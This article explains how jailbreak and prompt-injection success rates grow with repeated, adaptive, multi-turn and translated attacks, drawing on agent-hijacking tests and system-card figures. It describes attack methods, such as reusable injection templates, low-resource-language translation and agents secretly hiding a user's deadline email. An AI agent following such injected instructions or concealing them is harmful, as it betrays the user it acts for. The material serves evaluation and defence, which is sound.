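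Translating responses into English before judging them doesn't necessarily prevent judging errors. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) had GPT-4o judge the same responses in the original language and in English translation. GPT-4o labelled more of the Igbo and Swahili responses harmful after translation. A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled fewer responses harmful than GPT-4o did in every lower-resource language tested. A difference between languages in published success rates can therefore come from the judge, the assistant or both.

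Some judges do well outside English. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports values of 0.81 to 0.84 between its judge and native speakers of Hindi, Bengali and Marathi when the only labels were safe and unsafe. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports about 0.64 with four labels, pooled over South Asian languages. A pooled figure can hide a language in which the judge is nearly useless. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found pooled figures in earlier work and a study that used GPT-4 to judge Arabic without checking any of its verdicts against a human's.

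### Checking the judge on the whole test

Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating a judge in the way the test will use it, including any step that picks the best of many responses. A test that makes 100 attempts at each of 200 requests produces 20,000 responses, which is too many for people to read. But a judge with a false positive rate of 1% would produce only about 200 false alarms, and people can read those along with the real successes. If every flagged response for a request is a false alarm, the tester should continue with the remaining attempts before recording the request as refused.

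Misses are harder to find. If people read 300 randomly chosen unflagged responses and find no real successes, up to 1% of the rest, or almost 200 responses, could still be successes. It is more efficient to look where misses are likely, such as among evasive answers and responses on which two judges disagree. Nguyen and colleagues recommend labelling a representative sample as well, because a sample of suspicious cases can't show how common misses are overall. They also advise using a different judge for the final verdict from the one that guided the attack, since the attack can become tuned to that judge's verdicts.

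Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and each attack, and the same reasoning applies to languages. If a tester checks 100 verdicts spread evenly over 20 languages, each language gets only five. Even if all five verdicts in a language are correct, the judge's error rate in that language could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

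## Attackers who change their approach between attempts

The formulas so far describe an attacker who repeats a request or varies it at random, and who learns nothing from a refusal. But a refusal may show which part of the request the assistant objected to, and the attacker can change that part in the next attempt.

These attempts aren't independent, because each one depends on the responses to the earlier ones. If p<sub>j</sub> is the chance that attempt j succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed, then

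$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ attempts}) = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{k}(1-p_j)$$

When the attacker sends the same input each time, every p<sub>j</sub> equals p, which gives the earlier formula. If the chance instead starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after each refusal, the attacker has a 43% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, compared with 10% for an attacker who repeats the same input. With 20 attempts, the chances are 90% and 18%. A single-attempt test can't distinguish these two attackers, because it measures only p<sub>1</sub>.

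The chance of success can also fall from one attempt to the next. An attacker may pursue an idea that doesn't work, and an assistant may become more likely to treat messages as attacks after receiving many of them, as Fiu did in the email challenge.

Testers can check whether an attacker is learning by taking the requests that have failed on every earlier attempt and measuring what share of them succeed on the next one. With plain repetition this share falls, because the easy requests drop out first. On Mixed, the invented assistant whose requests differ in difficulty, it is 1% on the first attempt, 0.5% on the eleventh and 0.09% on the 101st. If the share stays level or rises, the attacker is probably learning.

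### Fixed lists go out of date

Many tests use a fixed list of known attacks. After a developer trains a model on that list, those attacks can fail almost every time while the model remains vulnerable to new ones.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, showed how large this gap can be. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work and adapted it. Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time. One model trained to resist prompt injection had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks, and it let through 96% of the adapted ones. Three of the four filters they tested failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. (In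 a test of agents covered in the next section, newly made attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%.)

These are worst-case results. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, and their attack on the filters used each filter's confidence score, which the user of a product would rarely see. They tested whether the defences could be broken and didn't measure how much effort it would take. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

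The study also included a competition with more than 500 human participants. In the scenarios used to compare them, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. Some of that difference may come from the number of people trying.

A low success rate on an old list of attacks is therefore only weak evidence that a model is safe, though a fixed attack that still works is strong evidence of a problem. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested a recent Chinese model for FAR.AI. The model answered 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the researchers used one fixed attack for every request, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of them.

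Repeating the direct requests would have been far less effective. Even if every request had the same 0.3% chance, an attacker would need about 1,700 attempts at each to reach 99.4%. Someone has to find the fixed attack first, but then a person with no skill can use it and succeed on the first attempt. *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI's report on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out that nobody can patch copies of a downloadable model that are already in use, so a shared attack keeps working on them.

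When attackers change their approach between attempts, the cost of finding a successful attack may be more informative than the success rate. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, by FAR.AI, estimates this cost.

### Attacks that take several messages

A multi-turn attack can succeed where a single message fails for any of three reasons. The attacker can read each response before writing the next message. The earlier messages and responses also become part of the model's input, which changes the probabilities of what it writes next. Finally, each turn produces another response, which gives the attack another chance to get a harmful one.

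*SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports two attack success rates (ASRs), one based only on the last response of a conversation and another that counts a success in any of the first ten turns. The second gives the attacker up to ten chances, so it is closer to an ASR@10 than to an ASR@1, even though each request gets only one conversation.

Many automated attacks also use a judge to decide when to stop. *SEMA-Auto* warns that this inflates success rates, because the attack ends as soon as the judge counts a response as a success, even wrongly. The chance of a false positive grows with each turn, as it does with each repeated attempt.

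The first large study of multi-turn attacks by people came from the data company Scale AI in 2024. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced red-teamers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. Up to three people separately attempted each of 240 harmful requests, with a limit of 30 minutes per person. Other people and a GPT-4o judge then checked the successes.

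The human red-teamers succeeded on 52% to 88% of the requests, depending on the defence. Li and colleagues also ran six automated single-message attacks against three of the defences. At least one of the six succeeded on 8%, 10% and 68% of the requests, compared with 52%, 75% and 88% for the red-teamers. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average. Li and colleagues published 537 successful conversations, which contain 2,912 messages, or about five each.

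Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing these rates, because the red-teamers could also change the temperature and had up to three separate attempts. The study showed that a defence with a single-digit failure rate on automated tests could fail most of the time against skilled people, but it can't show how much of the difference came from their skill, the conversation or the extra attempts.

### Fifteen models and two tests

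*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks on closed commercial models. Conley and Chang work at Cisco, which sells networking and security products. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, with 2,006 single-turn prompts for each model. The multi-turn test had 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations across all 15 models.

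Single-turn success rates ran from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. These are the results for nine of the models:

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
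| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

The two tests rank the models very differently. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning look equally weak in the single-turn test, but in the multi-turn test Nova has the lowest attack success rate of the 15 models and Grok has the highest. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before it answers, roughly halved its multi-turn rate. A company could change that setting without realising that it affects safety.

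Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and system prompts of a finished product, so their rates don't show how often users of ChatGPT or Gemini would succeed. They also chose many of the prompts for being hard to resist. They don't report the sampling temperature.

The judge is a bigger problem, because the analysis takes its success labels from an existing Cisco dataset, and the report doesn't give the share of labelling done by people or the labels' error rate. When Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, rejudged five multi-turn attacks, one attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 87% under its own judge to 18% when three judges had to agree. The size of Cisco's multi-turn success rates, and perhaps some of the ranking, could depend on a judge that outsiders can't check.

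The intervals around the multi-turn rates are probably too narrow as well. Conley and Chang calculate them as if all the attacks were independent, which gives about ±3 percentage points for a rate of 12%. But each model faced roughly 466 attacks in 97 conversations. If the attacks within a conversation always succeeded or failed together, the interval would be more like ±6.5 points. The results are precise enough to separate Gemini 3 Pro from Claude Opus 4.5, but not to reliably rank the eight models with rates between 8% and 16%.

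The three Nova models had lower rates in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test, with Nova Lite's falling by 35 points, which points to another weakness in the comparison. An attacker with several turns can always open with the single-turn message, so the best multi-turn attack should do at least as well on the same goals. The two tests must therefore have differed in more than the number of turns, and the report doesn't say that their goals were matched. Whatever lowered Nova's rates could also have raised some of the other models' rates.

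Cisco has a commercial interest in the study's conclusion. In its blog post on the study, it argues that since no model is safe against persistent attackers, protection has to move outside the model, and it offers its own product, AI Defense, as an example. That may be good advice, but Conley and Chang didn't test the attacks against such protection. Cisco also cites its earlier study of eight downloadable models, in which multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn ones.

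### A better attack or more tries

Conley and Chang conclude that single-turn and multi-turn tests measure different weaknesses, but *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) found that automated multi-turn attacks were about as successful as resampling single-turn attacks, once it accounted for the attacker's ability to learn from refusals. If that holds generally, a conversation helps an attacker mainly because it provides more tries.

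The increases in Cisco's data are small enough that repetition alone could explain them. If every single-turn prompt had the same chance of success, about ten independent tries would raise the success rate against GPT-5.4 from 2.7% to 24.7%. Five to seven would be enough for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning. A mixture of easy and hard prompts would take more tries. Conley and Chang don't report how many responses a typical attack received, so readers can't check whether repetition would have produced the same rates. Repetition can't explain the decreases for the Nova models, because extra tries can't lower an attack's chance of success.

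Two studies of AI agents also found little general advantage from conversation. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained a model to attack another AI agent and compared single messages with conversations of up to three turns. On the hardest tasks, the best success rates during training were 73.1% for single messages and 77.4% for conversations. *APort Vault* (2026) tested agents that handle payments. At the middle difficulty levels, 10 of about 38,000 single-turn attacks succeeded, compared with 130 of about 36,000 multi-turn attacks. But 112 of the 130 successes came from one family of attacks, and the other families gained almost nothing from the extra turns. An average over all attacks can therefore make one weakness that depends on conversation look like a general one.

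*MultiBreak* (2026), by contrast, found that multi-turn jailbreaks exposed more failures than single-turn ones. It tested both on the same harmful goals, which Cisco's study apparently did not do. However, it allowed one attempt of each kind, and a six-turn conversation gives the model six chances to go wrong instead of one. The single-turn attacks may also have been weaker, because a separate program wrote them.

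Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested how much of a successful conversation the attack needed. They dropped the earliest messages and sent the rest, unchanged, in a new conversation. On average, about half of the messages were enough to get as far as the full conversation had. For attacks that had taken two turns, the second message alone was enough more than half the time. These results suggest that much of a conversation's value to the attacker lies in learning which messages work, though on average some of the earlier messages were still necessary.

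Wei and colleagues also gave failed attacks five more turns. In tests of one attack method on six models, continuing the same conversation raised the success rate by 8.8 percentage points on average. Starting a new conversation with only the useful part of the old one raised it by 17.4 points. Part of this advantage may come from the extra attempts needed to find the useful part, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models become steadily easier to attack as a conversation gets longer.

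Zhang and colleagues found signs that both learning and extra tries matter. They gave five multi-turn attacks the same limit of ten messages and required three judges to agree on each success. On all four models tested, the two attacks that based each message on the conversation so far did best. On GPT-4o, they succeeded on 67% and 60% of requests, compared with 45% or less for the three that planned their messages in advance. The number of tries also had a large effect. On GPT-5, one attack's success rate fell from 81% with up to 50 messages to 46% with ten. When the researchers ran attacks repeatedly, one that used the same strategy every time did about as well as one that used a new strategy on each run.

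None of these studies fully separates learning from conversation and extra tries. An experiment that did would need four attackers:

| Attacker | Reads earlier responses | Starts a new conversation each time |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats one message | no | yes |
| Rewords the message at random | no | yes |
| Rewords it after reading the refusals | yes | yes |
| Continues one conversation | yes | no |

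All four attackers would need the same goals, model, settings and judge, and the same number of responses from the assistant. The gap between the second and third would measure the value of learning, and the gap between the third and fourth would measure what the conversation adds. If the third and fourth did equally well, the simpler explanation would be right for that model and kind of attack. If the fourth stayed clearly ahead however many responses each received, Conley and Chang would be right that single-turn tests miss a separate weakness. *APort Vault* suggests the answer may differ between families of attacks, so the results should be reported separately for each family.

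Cisco could run a simpler check on the models it tested by sending each single-turn prompt ten times instead of once. If ranking the models by ASR@10 gave the same order as the multi-turn test, repetition would explain most of the change in ranking between the single-turn and multi-turn tests. If Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning still had similar scores, most of the change would need another explanation.

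## Repeated prompt injection against agents

Someone trying to jailbreak an assistant has to send every message, receives every refusal and may lose the account. Prompt injection takes less work per attempt when the target is an agent, meaning an assistant that acts for its user by reading email, running code or using websites. The attacker writes the hostile instructions once and leaves them where agents will find them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 points out that one such text on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes it, so the attacker doesn't need to target anyone in particular. Each time an agent reads the text, the attacker gets another attempt without doing more work. An attacker can also aim many attempts at one agent, such as by emailing the same inbox every day.

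The user may not notice any of this. An agent that ignores the hidden instructions can finish its task instead of refusing, so the user gets an ordinary summary of the inbox, and the summary can look the same after a successful attack.

Suppose 1,000 agents read the page and the attack has a 0.5% chance of succeeding on each. On average, the attacker takes over five agents. If the outcomes are independent, the accumulation formula gives a 99% chance of at least one success. But they may not be independent, because all the agents see the same text and many may run on the same model. In the extreme case, a page works on every agent or on none, so the attacker has a 0.5% chance of taking over all 1,000, and the average is still five. Attackers who can practise on their own copy of the agent will publish only a page that works, so the average success rate from a test greatly underestimates theirs.

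### Five tasks, 25 attempts each

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, gave an early demonstration of how repeated attacks affect agents in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 and updated that December. The paper describes tests of agents running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in October 2024. The model was one of the most resistant to hijacking attacks at the time.

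CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test suite that simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and the chat program Slack. The agent gets a legitimate task from its user and, while working on it, comes across text containing an attacker's instructions to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent carries them out.

To measure the effect of repetition, CAISI chose five tasks that an attacker might try to make an agent carry out. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and the worst was to steal the user's largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The attacks' average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt each to 80% with 25 attempts each, so more than half of the attacks that would have failed in a single-attempt test worked on a later try.

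If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, practically all of them would have succeeded within 25 attempts. The 20% that still failed must mostly have been attacks with very little chance of success. The average also doesn't reflect how much damage each task would do. The agent often ran a malicious script, which can give an attacker control of the user's computer. It carried out the file theft less often, but CAISI warns against dismissing that risk, since the harm would be much greater than from a stray email.

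In another experiment, CAISI staff worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks on some of the office tasks, then tried them on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the other three simulated settings, which they weren't designed for. Repeating the old attacks many times might not have revealed this weakness.

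### 272,000 attempts on 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later and much larger test, a public competition that Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to take over agents, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, which came from nine developers, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

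The competition covered agents that call software tools, agents that write code, and agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard. In each scenario, the participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email or a comment in a program. In one scenario, the agent was supposed to check for urgent messages. The attack had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user would miss the deadline.

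In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks to count as successful. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final answer kept the attack hidden from the user. The published rates are therefore lower than the rates of harmful action. For Opus 4.5, only 24% of the attacks that passed the first check also passed the second, which implies that the agent took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts rather than the published 0.5%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure was about 16% rather than 8.5%. An operator whose agent can send money should probably use the higher figures, because a user who learns of a transfer afterwards may be unable to reverse it.

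Participants saw the whole conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to trigger, advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. That seems too strong, since the rates leave out harmful actions that the agent disclosed, and the average includes many weak attempts by beginners. A skilled attacker could do better than the average participant even with less information.

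A model's capability was a poor guide to its resistance to attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. CAISI, which helped with the analysis, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that such comparisons can help companies choose a model for their agents.

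After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model that could run them. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model will read a page would therefore do best to develop the attack on a strong model. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

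The attacks were also fairly reliable. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed them on the Claude and GPT models where they had first succeeded, at least half worked again. By comparison, the jailbreaks that Hughes and colleagues repeated worked only about 30% of the time. Reliability is especially useful to an attacker who can put an attack on a web page and wait for agents to read it.

### A low rate per attempt and a certain break

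Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate in the competition, at 0.5%, but participants made about 12,000 attempts against it, so about 60 succeeded. At that rate, at least one success in 12,000 independent attempts is almost certain.

But these successes weren't spread evenly. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and hundreds of attempts failed in some of the others. They made an average of about 325 attempts per scenario, so if every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, they would be expected to succeed in about 30 scenarios. Uneven effort may explain part of the gap, since participants chose which scenarios to attack. The rest suggests that the scenarios varied widely in difficulty for Opus 4.5, as requests do for Mixed, the invented assistant.

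A company that uses the model for one kind of task therefore can't rely on the average. The 0.5% figure is probably too high if its agent works in conditions like those in the 24 unbroken scenarios, but the true rate could be several times higher if the conditions are like those in the other 13. The company won't know which case applies unless it tests its own agent.

For every model, the total number of successes rose roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts, so participants weren't running out of attacks that worked. This doesn't conflict with the flattening curves described earlier, because the competition's total also counts further successes in scenarios that participants had already broken. For several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the total rose faster for a while between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because someone had found an effective attack that could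 be reused. (A few skilled people had a large influence on the results.)

### Rates by number of attempts

Some developers now publish how the success rate of attacks grows with the number of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 is an early example. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The measured rate was close to this calculation at ten attempts but well below it at 100, because the attacker was increasingly left with targets that resisted.

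Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted every attack in the coding test described earlier. When it operated a screen without added safeguards, the attacks' success rate rose from 17.8% for a single attempt to 78.6% by the 200th, according to VentureBeat. Safeguards reduced the rate by the 200th attempt to 57.1%. The 78.6% and 57.1% figures match 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of scenarios in Anthropic's later screen test. The safeguards may therefore have protected only three more scenarios, too few to show how well they work in general.

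In July 2026, Anthropic published results for Opus 5 on a newer Gray Swan benchmark. It has 28 scenarios, and its 1,130 attacks come from a later round of the competition. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. These are the rates within 15 attempts for the models in Anthropic's comparison:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
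| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts did on Opus 5. Anthropic ran this comparison itself. It tested its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, so the conditions don't obviously favour Anthropic's models. Anthropic says the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable, because participants had developed some of the attacks against that model.

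The main limitation is the fixed set of attacks. Gray Swan and its partners chose them because they transferred well between models, and nobody adapted them to Opus 5. The curve also stops at 15 attempts, far fewer than an attacker would get from a popular web page.

### The same rate in different settings

Anthropic also tests its models against attackers that adapt, and reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. The figures in this table are for models in reasoning mode without added safeguards:

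| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% (13 of 40 scenarios) | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.45% (8 of 40) |
| Operating a screen | 200 | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.82% (4 of 14) |
| Web browser | 10 | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |

Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded at almost the same rate when it was coding as when it was operating a screen. But the coding attacks succeeded in about a third of the scenarios, while the screen attacks succeeded in only one. In that scenario, about 15 of 200 attempts (7.5%) succeeded, and all 2,600 attempts in the other 13 failed. An operator who saw only the overall screen rate of 0.54% would underestimate the risk in that scenario and overestimate it in the others.

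Anthropic's safeguards include probes, which are filters that check what the agent reads for hidden instructions before the agent acts. With the safeguards on, the overall attack success rate fell from 0.54% to 0.25%, but about seven of the 200 attempts in the weak scenario still succeeded. At that rate, an attacker making 100 independent attempts in that scenario would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The test also doesn't show how common such weak scenarios are. Only one of the 14 scenarios was weak, so the exact 95% confidence interval for the proportion runs from 0.2% to 34%.

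The probes had a larger effect in the coding test, where they cut the number of broken scenarios for Opus 5 from 13 to 4. For Mythos 5, the number rose from 8 to 11 with probes on, even though the share of successful attempts fell slightly. The rise is probably due to chance, since a filter that only checks for hidden instructions shouldn't make an agent easier to attack.

These tests are harsher than real conditions in some ways. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. In the coding test, however, Anthropic used an attacker trained on earlier models against Opus 5 without further training. An attacker trained on Opus 5 might have done better.

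The browser result got the most attention because of the clean test with auto mode, which combines the probes with a filter that blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts this result with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The table shows that without the safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios, even though the attackers had only ten attempts at each.

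### What the companies disclose

Anthropic's disclosures let outsiders make most of these calculations because they give the rate for several numbers of attempts, in several settings, with and without safeguards. When the company published this breakdown by setting for Opus 4.8, VentureBeat noted that other developers didn't provide one.

As mentioned earlier, OpenAI has since reported an 8.5% success rate within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra. Including the number of attempts makes the rate more useful, but a rate for only one number of attempts can't show how fast it would keep rising with more.

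For some models, the rates by number of attempts come from a competitor. In Anthropic's comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna is more than twice as vulnerable as Sol on the same benchmark. A company that chose Luna because it is in the same family as Sol would take on a much larger risk than with Sol.

Opus 5's rates shouldn't be read as the rates for Anthropic's later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), summarizes the result by calling the model more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that their system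 card also has a section on prompt injection.

### Why the figures don't form one trend

It is tempting to put the published rates in order of date and conclude that attacks within 10 to 15 attempts have fallen from 33.6% on Opus 4.5 to 2.0% on Opus 5. But the tests differed as well as the models, and the results for Opus 4.5 alone show how much this can matter. Three sets of attacks connected with Gray Swan gave three different success rates for a single attempt on that model:

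- 0.5% in the competition, where every attempt counted, including poor ones.
- 2.5% when Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks that had succeeded on at least one model.
- 4.7% in the test with strong attacks that The Decoder reported.

The 4.7% rate is more than nine times the competition's 0.5%. The 0.2% for Opus 5 looks like a modest improvement on 0.5% but a very large one on 4.7%.

The same problem affects comparisons between companies. The attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts was 20.0% in Anthropic's comparison and 27.0% in OpenAI's, although both companies used tests from Gray Swan. Different attacks, model settings or safeguards could explain the gap. Turning off reasoning alone raised the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's coding test from 7.03% to 17.44%, and attackers broke 38 of the 40 scenarios instead of 23. The competition ran most models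 with reasoning off, while Anthropic's newer comparison had it on.

Benchmarks also stop being useful as models improve. Anthropic has retired an older one, Agent Red Teaming, because several generations of Claude had resisted almost all its attacks and the scores no longer distinguished them. A new benchmark with harder attacks can raise the attack success rate even if the next model is safer.

Comparisons within one test are much more reliable, and two tests show large improvements between successive models. On the newer Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In OpenAI's test, it fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra.

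Both companies tested Sol, so its results can be used to roughly compare Astra with Opus 5. Astra's rate was about 31% of Sol's in OpenAI's test. If the same ratio held in Anthropic's test, Astra's rate there would be about 6%, compared with 2.0% for Opus 5. This is a guess, because the ratio may depend on the attacks. A proper comparison would test both models with the same attacks under the same settings.

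## Why safeguards differ between languages

An assistant can give different results in different languages even when the model, the attack and the settings stay the same. In the best-known demonstration, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (October 2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into twelve languages with Google Translate, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that the English originals succeeded less than 1% of the time. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), puts the success rate after translation at 79% for low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, and under 15% for high-resource ones.

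The 79% is a combined rate for a group of low-resource languages. Yong and colleagues assumed an attacker who picks the language to suit the request, so they counted a request as broken if any language in the group worked. The figure is therefore an ASR@k with one attempt per language. Four languages that each worked 32% of the time, independently, would produce about the same figure.

Another early study, *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), found that harmful answers were about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when users weren't trying to attack the model. Speakers of low-resource languages may therefore get less protection when they use their own language.

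The best current models do far better on tests of this kind. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 for safety both in English and across four languages combined, so the prompts were too easy to reveal any difference between languages for these two models. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 across all four languages. English prompts made up a quarter of the combined set, so its score in the other three languages was about 0.49.

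### Fewer refusals or more harm

Some studies of language differences count harmful answers, and others count every response that isn't a refusal. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) defines measures that show how the two are related:

$$\text{ASR} = (1-\text{refusal rate})\times\text{harmful share}$$

The harmful share is the proportion of unrefused responses that contain harmful help. If a model refuses 90% of requests in English and 80% of its other responses are harmful, its attack success rate is 8%. If it refuses only 50% in another language, but only 16% of its other responses are harmful because the rest are garbled or off-topic, its attack success rate is also 8%. A study that counted only refusals would report a gap of 40 percentage points between the two languages, even though attacks succeed equally often in both.

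Two tests of Llama 3.1 8B suggest how much the definition of success can matter. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) counted every coherent response as a success unless the judge called it a refusal, and reported a 100% success rate in Yoruba. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) counted unsafe responses and found five to eight among 75 requests in each of five languages, including Yoruba, and none in English. The tests also used different requests and judges, which could explain some of the difference. But many of the Yoruba responses counted as successes in *Minionese* were probably useless to an attacker, as in the earlier test where a translation attack scored 96.0% under one judge and 2.7% under another.

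The second test still points to a real gap between English and the other languages. Across the five languages, 9.3% of responses were unsafe, while all 75 English responses were safe. If English had the same 9.3% rate, a result like that would happen less than once in 1,000 tests. The rates for single languages are much weaker evidence. The highest, 24% for one group of Yoruba requests, is based on six responses judged unsafe, which no Yoruba speaker checked.

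Tests of agents avoid part of the problem, because garbled text can't send a payment or delete a file. *Lumen-bench* (2026) compared how each of 30 models handled the same scenarios in different languages. In one condition, Llama 3.1 8B took a harmful action in 1.2% of the English requests it completed and 40.2% of the Hindi ones. That is an extreme case, but under a neutral system prompt the 30 models also tended to do worse in Hindi and Spanish than in English. Spanish is a high-resource language, so a shortage of text can't fully explain these differences.

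Poor comprehension can also make a model look safer than it is. *MSTS* (2025) tested models that read both text and images. In ten languages other than English, 47.8% of responses from one of them, MiniCPM 2.6, were safe only because the model hadn't understood the request, compared with 5.0% in English. An update that improves such a model's comprehension of a language could make it more dangerous in that language. A model's poor writing in a language can also hide danger. When *IndicSafeEval* required a model to reply in English to Punjabi requests about illegal activity, the attack success rate rose from 69% to 82%.

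### Training and filters built around English

The simplest explanation for the gap is that developers do most refusal training in English. Lemofouet and colleagues point out that this training depends on large sets of labelled examples and human feedback, which barely exist for many languages. A model then has to apply what it learned in English to requests in Yoruba or Khmer.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found the pattern that this explanation predicts. They grouped 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

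| Share of Common Crawl | Examples | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | English, German, Japanese | 87.9% |
| 0.1% to 1% | Arabic, Korean, Hindi | 78.9% |
| Under 0.1% | Swahili, Yoruba, Khmer | 43.9% |

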